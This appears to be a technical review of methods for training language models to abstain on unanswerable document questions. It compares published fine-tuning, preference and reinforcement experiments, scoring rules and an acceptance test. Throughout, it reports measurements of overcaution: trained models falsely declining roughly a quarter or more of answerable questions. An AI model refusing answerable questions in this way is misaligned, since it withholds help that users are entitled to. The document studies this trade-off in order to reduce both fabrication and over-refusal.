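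Two other comparisons in the paper suggest that the number of examples isn't the main factor. When Liu and colleagues replaced the human-written dialogues with ones generated by GPT-3.5, still including 1,500 unanswerable exchanges, correct abstention fell from 77.7% to 55.4% on QuAC and from 68.8% to 45.1% on DoQA. The average score across all ten test datasets barely changed. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the better quality of the human annotations. For the generated dialogues, a program found the evidence by searching for passages that shared four-word phrases with the answer, which can miss a paraphrase.

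The starting model also mattered. A later version built on Llama 3 70B, with a similar training recipe plus some data on tables and finance, scored higher overall but abstained correctly on only 48.3% of QuAC's unanswerable questions. Liu and colleagues say this is because the Llama 3 versions tended to answer from their own knowledge. A team that moves to a newer model may therefore need to retest a recipe that worked on the old one.

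A cleaner comparison comes from *Listen, Think, and Understand* (Gong, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which trained a model called LTU on 5.7 million questions about audio clips. GPT-3.5 wrote 3.8 million of these questions from text descriptions of the clips, and about 6.5% of those had no answer in the description. For these, LTU was trained to reply that the answer could not be determined from the audio. For example, a recording of a bell doesn't reveal whether the bell belongs to a church or a school.

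LTU declined 69.3% of a set of unanswerable questions when trained with these examples, compared with 51.9% when trained without them. Its average score on ordinary sound classification hardly changed, at 50.3 with the examples and 50.0 without.

This isolates the effect of the unanswerable examples better than ChatQA does, and the effect is clearly positive. But Gong and colleagues report no false abstention rate, so LTU may also have declined more questions it could answer. Its stable score on sound classification doesn't rule this out, because that task gives little opportunity to abstain. The test questions also couldn't be answered from the text descriptions, but Gong and colleagues acknowledge that LTU might have been able to answer some of them from the audio.

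LTU still declined about half of these questions without any unanswerable examples in its training, even though answer-only fine-tuning removed abstention completely in the Mistral experiment. LTU's language component had already been trained to follow instructions, and its original weights were frozen, so it may have kept a tendency to decline from that earlier training. But Mistral's original weights were frozen too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

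### A matched comparison from 2026

The closest recent test for document questions is Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*. They took 2,400 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and gave each question four contexts:

- a weakly related text that does not support the answer
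- a text with part of the evidence but a necessary fact missing
- the smallest text that supports the answer
- that same text with extra supporting or harmless material

If the question is when the library opened, the second context might state that it opened in the same year as the town hall, and the third would add the town hall's date. The model should abstain on the first two contexts and answer on the others.

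Sato and colleagues trained the answer-only version by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on the sufficient contexts alone. They trained three other versions on the insufficient contexts as well, with abstention as the target, so half of the context examples taught the model to decline. Of these three, boundary training adds a penalty when the model doesn't switch from abstaining to answering at the right context. Token-level abstention adds a special rejection word and uses its probability while generating the answer. Question-level refusal first decides whether the model is sure enough to answer.

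| Version | Unsupported answers, unanswerable questions | False abstentions | Exact matches, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 77.8% | 0% | 54.6% |
| Boundary training | 9.5% | 23.4% | 45.9% |
| Token-level abstention | 10.1% | 23.6% | 47.9% |
| Question-level refusal | 16.3% | 24.7% | 43.8% |

All three methods cut unsupported answers by more than 60 points, and each left the model wrongly declining about a quarter of the answerable questions. Including the insufficient contexts made much more difference than which method was used. However, Sato and colleagues did not run plain fine-tuning on the same mix, which would have completely isolated the effect of the data.

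The version with boundary training declined 23.4% of the answerable questions, but exact matches fell by only 8.7 points. The answer-only version probably got many of the declined questions wrong. On answerable questions, unsupported answers also fell, from 24.8% to 8.3%.

The figure of 77.8% seems a little low. The answer-only version abstained on none of the insufficient contexts in a separate test, so one would expect it to give an unsupported answer to nearly every unanswerable question here. The automatic judge seems to have accepted about a fifth of its answers as supported. Either the judge was lenient or the context did answer some of the questions, and Sato and colleagues did not have people check.

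Differences in the data probably explain much of the large contrast with Joren and colleagues' result. Sato and colleagues removed chains whose insufficient context gave away the answer or whose sufficient context failed to support it. Their training data therefore shouldn't reward a specific answer when the context is insufficient, whereas most of Joren and colleagues' insufficient examples did. Sato and colleagues also used a 50% share of abstentions instead of 20%, and trained for 400 updates. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

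Sato and colleagues used only one small model, trained each version of it once, and kept contexts to at most 1,400 characters, or a few paragraphs. The false abstention rate could be quite different for a forty-page report. They also give no results for the untuned model, which might already have abstained on many of the unanswerable questions.

### Starting from a model that already abstains

Other recent work uses the untuned model as its baseline and omits the answer-only version. Thakur and colleagues ran their Minecraft test on three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. Trust-Align 3B and 7B learned to answer only from retrieved documents by training on pairs of better and worse replies. Abstain-R1 3B learned through reinforcement learning to reply "I don't know" and name the missing information.

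Trust-Align training raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.0% to 89.7% for the larger one. But both models then attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions. Accuracy on those questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger one.

Some of this caution comes from a difference in rules, because the Minecraft test allows answers from memory and Trust-Align does not. That difference can't explain most of the caution, since the search returned the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions. Abstain-R1 struck a better balance, with 87.7% correct abstention and 73.1% of answerable questions attempted. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not specially tuned to abstain, matched that abstention rate while attempting 78.7%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that such training moves a model along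 the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off itself.

*SAGE-QA* (2026) reports a better outcome on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0. Untuned open-weight models often answered when they should have abstained. Fine-tuned Llama models did better on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Answers score higher when they match the reference wording, so some of the gain on answerable questions may come from learning the expected format. The fine-tuned 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models gave almost the same number of correct answers, but the larger one correctly abstained on 327 more questions.

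Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* that models that got better at refusing did not necessarily become more accurate overall. The models refused too many questions they could have answered, although one form of fine-tuning reduced this.

The training method can matter even when the data already includes unanswerable questions. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions about time, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but the correct reply was "No Answer". Adding reinforcement learning improved how well the models detected unanswerable questions by 20% over supervised fine-tuning alone, but both methods could make a model overconfident.

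Their scoring rule may be part of the reason. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, an exactly correct answer earned 2 points, a correct abstention earned 1, and a false abstention or a fabricated answer earned nothing. Suppose a question has a 40% chance of being unanswerable and the model's best guess has a 25% chance of being exactly right. Abstaining earns 0.4 points on average and guessing earns at least 0.5, so training favours the guess even though it will be wrong about three times in four. Partial credit for answers that share words with the reference further raises the average score for guessing.

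### Which baseline, and which measure

The right baseline for a model trained on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions depends on what the team would otherwise do. If the team has to fine-tune anyway, for example because its raw model doesn't follow instructions, the baseline is the same model trained only on answerable questions. Adding unanswerable questions nearly always increases abstention compared with that baseline. If the team already has a model that follows instructions and sometimes abstains, the baseline is that original model. Mixed training failed to beat the original in the Mistral experiment, but this failure is not inevitable, since it beat both baselines on abstention in the mathematics tests of *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.

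Whether the training appears to help can also depend on the measure. On MuSiQue, Mistral trained with "I don't know" targets on insufficient contexts abstained more often than the answer-only version (2.2% against 0%), but it also gave more wrong answers (74.8% against 68.6%).

When a study gives separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions, a simple calculation combines them. Let *L* be the fall in the share of answerable questions that the model gets right, and *G* the rise in the share of unanswerable questions on which it correctly abstains. If a correct abstention is worth as much as a correct answer, the mixed training pays off when the share of unanswerable questions among real users' questions is above

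L / (L + G)

| Mixed version | Baseline | L | G | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Instruct, JDocQA (inferred counts) | answer-only | 3.0 points | 49.2 points | 6% |
| PLaMo-13B, JDocQA (inferred counts) | answer-only | 9.7 points | 45.8 points | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, boundary training | answer-only | 8.7 points | about 90 points | 9% |
| Trust-Align 3B, Minecraft | untuned | 26.4 points | 53.6 points | 33% |
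| Trust-Align 7B, Minecraft | untuned | 33.4 points | 32.7 points | 51% |

The figures are rough. Those for JDocQA are probably too low, because an answer-only model might have abstained in words the scoring did not accept. The figure for boundary training assumes that the answer-only version never abstained and that every reply not judged unsupported was an abstention.

Even so, the break-even shares explain why PLaMo-13B and StableLM-Instruct had different results. About 11% of the test questions in the recovered counts were unanswerable, which is above StableLM-Instruct's break-even share and below PLaMo-13B's. If a quarter of the questions had been unanswerable, the same PLaMo-13B model would have counted as a success.

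The calculation also treats a wrong answer as no worse than an abstention. If wrong answers do harm, the break-even share falls for any version that gives fewer of them. For boundary training, the mixed version could then be worthwhile even if every user's question had an answer, because it also gave fewer unsupported answers on answerable questions. For Mistral, no penalty for wrong answers would help, because both versions with "I don't know" targets gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than either the untuned model or the answer-only version on both datasets.

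## Choosing the unanswerable examples and checking the result

A team training a model on unanswerable questions has to choose how many to include, how closely each passage should match its question, what the model should reply, and how to train it. There is little published evidence on some of these choices, so the team will have to compare some options itself.

### How many to include

In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on 98,648 examples to answer bank customers' questions from retrieved documents. In 17,795 of these examples, which came from real banking conversations, the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer, so the target reply was "I don't know".

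They tried making 10% to 30% of the examples unanswerable, in steps of two percentage points, and chose 22%. With too few unanswerable examples, the model gave plausible answers that the passages did not support. Above 26%, it declined far more questions that it should have answered. They give no figures for the individual percentages, so we can't tell how much worse 16% or 28% was.

It is also unclear what the 22% refers to. The 17,795 unanswerable examples make up 18% of the full set. Katerenchuk and colleagues may have got 22% by dividing by the 80,853 other examples instead. They trained in two stages and put all the unanswerable examples in the second, where these made up 46% of that stage's data. Someone copying the recipe could reasonably make 18%, 22% or 46% of the training examples unanswerable.

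When Katerenchuk and colleagues trained a model on all the data at once, it declined to answer 46.5% of the test questions, compared with 13.2% after training on the same examples in two stages. How often a model declines therefore depends on the order of training, not only on the share of unanswerable examples.

FinRAG-12B abstained on 12.0% of the 258 banking questions in the main test, the untuned Gemma on 4.3% and GPT-4.1 on 20.2%. Katerenchuk and colleagues call the untuned Gemma's rate unsafe and GPT-4.1's excessive. But they don't report how many of the questions were unanswerable, so it's hard to tell from these rates whether a model abstained too rarely or too often.

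Their other results imply that the test contains at least 47 unanswerable questions. The version trained on everything at once declined 120 questions, and 39% of those refusals (47) were correct. FinRAG-12B declined 31 questions, so it must have answered at least 16 that it should have declined. GPT-4.1 declined 52, which could be close to the right number, although some of those refusals may have been on the wrong questions.

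The untuned Gemma also had a higher F1 score, 0.964 against 0.936 for FinRAG-12B and 0.900 for GPT-4.1. This score covers only answerable questions, so false abstentions lower it but correct ones have no effect. The result suggests that the training hurt performance on ordinary questions, though it doesn't show that the untuned model was better overall. The developers sell the system to banks and tested it on private data, so nobody else can easily check these results.

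The best share of unanswerable examples probably depends on the model, the data and the order of training. Shi and colleagues got good results with 10% in mathematics, and Sato and colleagues used half. A team could train separate models with shares of 10%, 20% and 40%, keep everything else the same, and compare both error rates.

### How closely the passages should match the question

The easiest way to make an unanswerable example is to pair a question with a random passage. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024), Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva tested whether training on such examples teaches a model to abstain on harder cases. They fine-tuned T5-XL, an older Google model, on real search questions, some paired with a passage that answered them and others with a random passage and the target "unanswerable".

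ChatGPT wrote two kinds of misleading passage for the test. The first discussed the question without giving the answer. For example, when the question was who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, the passage praised the actor's performance without naming anyone. The second mentioned the answer in an unrelated setting, such as Jack Gleeson, who plays Joffrey, walking through Dublin. The table shows how often the model abstained before and after Abdumalikov and colleagues added unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 to its training data.

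| Test passage | Trained with random passages | SQuAD 2.0 questions added |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Discusses the question, lacks the answer | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| Mentions the answer, off the topic | 68.1% | 100.0% |

The model trained with random passages had apparently learned to check whether the passage was on topic. This check is almost useless in a RAG system, because the search is designed to return on-topic passages. A smaller T5 model showed the same pattern.

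The near-perfect scores in the last column warrant some caution because Abdumalikov and colleagues report no false abstention rate, and ChatGPT wrote all the related passages. A model could have scored just as well by abstaining whenever a passage read unlike its ordinary training passages. The researchers could have ruled this out by also having ChatGPT write passages that contain the answer.

They also had ChatGPT write passages that discussed the question and then mentioned the answer without connecting the two. A T5-XL model trained without the SQuAD 2.0 questions abstained on only 0.4% of these and picked out the correct answer in 70.7%. When they replaced that answer with a wrong one of the same type, the model picked the wrong one 60.2% of the time. Most of the effect therefore came from the passage containing something that looked like an answer, though the ten-point gap suggests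 the model also favoured answers it had already learned.

For a company's own documents, the simplest source of difficult examples is the search system that will serve real users. A developer can run each training question through it, remove every passage that supports the answer, and keep the closest matches that are left. Someone then has to check a sample, because a passage may still give the answer in other words. Some passages that mention the correct answer in an unrelated role are also worth including. If the answer is "1931", for example, one might be a library pamphlet that gives 1931 as the year a local bridge opened.

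### What the model should reply

A fixed phrase such as "I don't know" is the easiest target answer to write and count. Its main weakness is that the user doesn't learn what the document lacks. It can also make comparisons unfair, as in JDocQA, where exact-match scoring gave no credit for abstaining in other words.

The model can also write its own refusals. When Finlayson and colleagues repaired their training data, they generated refusals by giving the original model a system message telling it to refuse every request. After training, when asked who a character called Hawk was in a film, the model replied that the passage did not mention Hawk in connection with that film.

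The reasoning is that a reply the model would already write requires less change to its weights than somebody else's wording, so training on it should do less damage to other abilities. After training on the original answers, 49.1% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's refusals were on questions whose passages contained the answer, compared with 45.2% after training on the model's own replies. These results fit the idea but don't test it directly, because the training set of the model's own replies replaced the ordinary answers as well as adding the refusals, and Finlayson and colleagues did not train a version with a fixed refusal phrase.

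A model's own refusals can also be vague. In one reply from the same study, the model asks for more context and recommends an online music database, which does not help someone who wants to know what the passage covers. When refusals vary in wording, a judge has to count them, because a search for one phrase will miss most of them.

The most useful refusal identifies what is missing, as in "The pamphlet lists opening hours but not when the library was built." In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model to do this. In one example, a problem requires finding *x*² + *y* but never defines *y*. The model should reply that *y* is undefined, rather than ask about something that would not help.

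The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on 4,600 examples with written reasoning, in which the refusals identified the missing information. They then trained it with reinforcement learning. When a question was unanswerable, the model earned 0.3 points for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judged that its explanation matched a reference explanation. On their test of about 2,900 questions, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model both abstained and correctly explained why rose from 0.6% to 55.1%.

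Most of that skill seems to come from the examples. The figure was only 8.5% when Liang and colleagues skipped the supervised stage, compared with 50.2% when they kept that stage but removed the reward for a correct explanation. A team that wants informative refusals can probably get most of the benefit by writing good target responses, without also rewarding correct explanations.

An explanation of why a question can't be answered can itself be wrong. If the model replies that the pamphlet gives no building date but that the town archive has one, the claim about the archive needs support too. The training targets should therefore describe only what the supplied context contains and lacks.

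### Supervised, preference or reinforcement training

A team can teach these replies by supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy a target reply, by reinforcement learning, or by preference training. Preference training uses a better and a worse reply to the same question and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse.

The Abstain-R1 experiments allow a rough comparison because every version began with the same 3-billion-parameter model. All figures are percentages.

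| Version | Correct abstention | Also explains why correctly | False abstention | Accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 9.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| Untuned, five examples in the prompt | 59.2 | 44.4 | 23.2 | 50.4 |
| Supervised, 4,600 examples | 51.9 | 37.0 | 17.3 | 55.4 |
| Supervised, larger set | 78.4 | 63.6 | 24.1 | 47.1 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 68.1 | 55.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |
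| Full method without unanswerable questions | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 67.5 |
| Full method without a penalty for false abstention | 82.4 | 63.8 | 36.2 | 46.1 |

On answerable questions, Liang and colleagues' full method scored about ten points lower than the version trained without unanswerable questions, which scored 67.5%. Much of the gap is probably false abstention, which was 20.4% with the full method and 0.5% without the unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues conclude that the full method keeps the model's performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untuned model's score of 48.8%.

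Reinforcement learning gave a better balance than supervised training on the larger set, with ten points less correct abstention but ten points more accuracy. That supervised version also needed a much stronger model to write its training replies. On the other hand, the reinforcement stage depends heavily on the scoring rule. On an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. Suppose the chance that a question is unanswerable is *u*, the chance that the model's answer is right if the question is answerable is *p*, and the chance that its explanation is accepted is *c*. Abstaining earns more on average when

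*u* × (0.3 + 0.7*c*) > (1 − *u*) × (1 + *p*)

If *p* and *c* are both 50%, the model should abstain only when it is at least 70% sure that the question is unanswerable. Without the penalty for false abstention, the threshold falls to about 43%. This fits the last row of the table, where the model abstained much more on both kinds of question.

These figures are only weak evidence about document questions, because the reinforcement stage used synthetic mathematics problems from Shi and colleagues, and the test mixes mathematics, medicine, ethics and reading comprehension.

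Trust-Align, by contrast, uses preference training. When Thakur and colleagues retested its two models on the Minecraft questions, both became very cautious and their answer accuracy fell by more than half. That test also gives credit for answers from memory, which Trust-Align teaches a model not to give, so the results don't show how well the training works on its own task.

In the retest, the smaller Trust-Align model abstained on 395 of the 700 answerable questions. The untuned model scored 43.2% on those questions, only slightly below its 49.1% average. The Trust-Align model scored 52.2% on the questions it attempted, compared with 50.3% for the untuned model on its own attempts. This suggests that the training did not teach the model to detect when it was likely to be wrong, because the questions it declined should then have been much harder than average.

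Preference training doesn't always make a model this cautious. Finlayson and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model to prefer its own best reply over one that the judge had passed over. It then refused 2 points less often than the untuned version, while supervised training on the same chosen replies made it refuse 7 points more often. The preference-trained version was less accurate than the supervised one on the questions it attempted (77.1% against 80.1%), but a smaller share of its refusals were on questions whose passages contained the answer (34.5% against 45.2%). When the preferred replies were human-written reference answers, accuracy collapsed in early trials, probably because those answers were too unlike the model's own writing.

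The choice of training method seems to matter less than which replies the method rewards. Supervised fine-tuning is the sensible place to start because it needs only questions and good target replies. A team can add preference pairs later to correct a particular fault. For example, if the model declines too many answerable questions, the team can add pairs that rank a supported answer above a false abstention.

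### Which existing examples to rewrite

A team may not need many new examples if it can find the existing ones that shape abstention. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied influence functions to four open-weight models of 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Influence functions estimate how a small change in the weight of one training example would change a model's behaviour.

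Their procedure was as follows:

1. Collect 300 questions that the model should decline, mostly because nobody knows the answer or because the question rests on a false statement.
2. Estimate how much each fine-tuning example raises or lowers the probability of abstaining on them.
3. Select examples from the two ends of the ranking, 2.5% of the fine-tuning data in each comparison.
4. Delete them, double their weight, or rewrite their replies, then retrain the model from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

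In one example that the method marked as helpful, the question was about the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*, and the reply was a refusal. In an example marked as harmful, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the reply was a confident comparison.

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of the prediction. Rewriting the replies worked much better. The models abstained more when Luo and colleagues replaced the replies with refusals, and less when they replaced them with direct answers. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting the same number of random examples. The researchers varied the wording of the refusals so that the result would not depend on one phrase.

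Luo and colleagues also selected examples by how strongly the model's internal activity indicated that the question was unanswerable. Rewriting the replies in these examples as answers reduced abstention about as much as rewriting those in the influential examples. Rewriting them as refusals increased abstention only a little, probably because many were already refusals. The best examples to rewrite as refusals therefore seem to be unanswerable questions that currently have a confident answer.

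This favours correcting the target of a faulty example over deleting it. The method is less certain to help with document questions. The increases were largest for questions with unknown answers or false premises, the kinds used to choose the examples. They were much smaller for questions whose context left out necessary information, the kind closest to grounded question answering. A team could choose the examples using its own document questions, but nobody has reported doing so. The influence estimates also require a lot of computation, so the kind of audit described earlier may be easier for a modest training set.

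### Leaving the model unchanged

Before training anything, a team should try a better prompt. In the Abstain-R1 experiments, putting five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the untuned model's correct abstention rate from 9.4% to 59.2%. When Thakur and colleagues gave the untuned model the prompt written for Abstain-R1, its correct abstention rate on the Minecraft questions rose to 75.7%, from 35.7% under their usual prompt. The trained model reached 87.7%, so about 40 of the 52 points of improvement came from the prompt. The trained model also attempted slightly fewer answerable questions than the untuned model did with the same prompt, 73.1% against 75.9%.

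The wording of the prompt also matters. FinRAG-12B's prompt instructs the model to reply "I don't know" if none of the sources are relevant. A passage about mortgage fees is relevant to a question about early repayment even if it doesn't give the penalty, so a model that follows the prompt literally should not abstain. If Katerenchuk and colleagues gave the untuned Gemma the same prompt, the wording could partly explain its low abstention rate. It would be better to instruct the model to reply "I don't know" if the sources do not contain the answer.

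A team can also let the model answer as usual and decide afterwards whether to show the reply. Joren and colleagues call their version of this selective generation. It has four steps:

1. **Estimate confidence.** For a commercial model, the prompt asks for the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and the system keeps the more probable one. For an open-weight model, the system samples 20 answers and asks the model five times whether the answer is correct.
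2. **Rate the context.** A separate model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. Joren and colleagues used FLAMe, the smaller rating model, and split long contexts into chunks of 1,600 tokens. They counted the context as sufficient if any chunk was.
3. **Predict errors.** A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to questions with known answers, combines the two signals into a probability that the reply is wrong.
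4. **Apply a threshold.** The system withholds the reply if that probability is too high.

The formula has this form, where the confidence is between 0 and 1 and the sufficiency label is 1 or 0:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × confidence + *c* × sufficient))

Suppose fitting gives *a* = 2, *b* = −4 and *c* = −1, and the system withholds replies with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. At 70% confidence, a reply has a 14% chance of being wrong if the context is sufficient, so the system shows it. If the context is insufficient, the chance is 31%, so the system withholds it. But a model that learned in training when the library was built might answer "1931" with 95% confidence. The chance of error is then 14% even if the pamphlet is insufficient, so the system shows the date.

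The method's main limitation for strict grounded question answering is that it predicts whether an answer is wrong, not whether the document supports it. It deliberately allows answers when the context is insufficient but the model's confidence appears high. Joren and colleagues designed it that way because models often answer correctly without sufficient context.

The combined score raised selective accuracy on HotpotQA compared with confidence alone at the same coverage. Google's Gemma 27B gained more than 10 points at low coverage, where the system answers only the questions it is surest about, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5 points when it answered about 70% of questions. The combined score did not improve Gemma's selective accuracy on MuSiQue, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly and the sufficiency label had zero weight in the fitted formula.

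A strict system can use a simpler rule and withhold every reply whose context the rater labels insufficient, but the rater's errors then become the system's errors. On the 115 hand-labelled pairs, FLAMe's published scores correspond to passing 10 of the 53 insufficient contexts and blocking 4 of the 62 sufficient ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example passed 4 insufficient contexts and blocked the same number of sufficient ones as FLAMe. Splitting the context into chunks can cause further errors, as it does for entailment models.

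With either rule, unlike with fine-tuning, the team can change the threshold or replace the rater without retraining the model or affecting how it answers anything else. But both rules require extra computation on every question, and sampling 20 answers may be too slow for a live product. The team also needs to check the fitted formula whenever the model, the search or the mix of questions changes.

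### An acceptance test

A team can test whether the training was worthwhile before deploying a fine-tuned model. It should set the pass marks before seeing any results.

1. **Compare the untuned, answer-only and mixed versions.** Give all three the same prompts, including the best prompt for the untuned model. Otherwise the test may credit the training with an improvement that came from the prompt.
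2. **Use related passages.** The unanswerable questions should come with passages that the live search really returns, checked by people for missing answers. A small extra group with random passages is useful for diagnosis, but its results should stay out of the main score.
3. **Report both error rates.** Give the fabrication and false abstention rates separately, along with premise denials and accuracy on attempted questions.
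4. **Include an unseen domain.** A bank that trained on mortgage questions might test on insurance policies, with both answerable and unanswerable questions. Katerenchuk and colleagues did test FinRAG-12B on a public set of questions about company filings, but reported only answer quality and citations, so we don't know whether its abstention carried over.
5. **Repeat the training.** Train each fine-tuned version two or three times with different random seeds. If the runs differ by more than the versions do, the comparison has not settled anything.

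The test needs enough questions to show reliably whether a model meets its pass marks. If a model fabricates answers to 8 of 400 unanswerable questions, the 95% interval for its true rate is about 1% to 4%, so the model would meet a 5% limit. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 unanswerable questions with no fabricated answers.

When a model fails, the pattern of errors usually suggests what to change.

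| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains with random passages but not with related ones | The unanswerable training examples were too easy | Add close passages that lack the answer |
| Few fabrications, many false abstentions | Too many unanswerable examples, or abstention targets on questions the context answers | Check the labels first, then lower the share |
| Many fabrications and many false abstentions | Training targets that don't match their contexts | Audit the examples as the model receives them |
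| Passes on familiar documents, fails in the unseen domain | The model learned cues from one type of document | Add examples from several domains |
| The untuned model does as well with the same prompt | The training added little | Keep the untuned model and the prompt |
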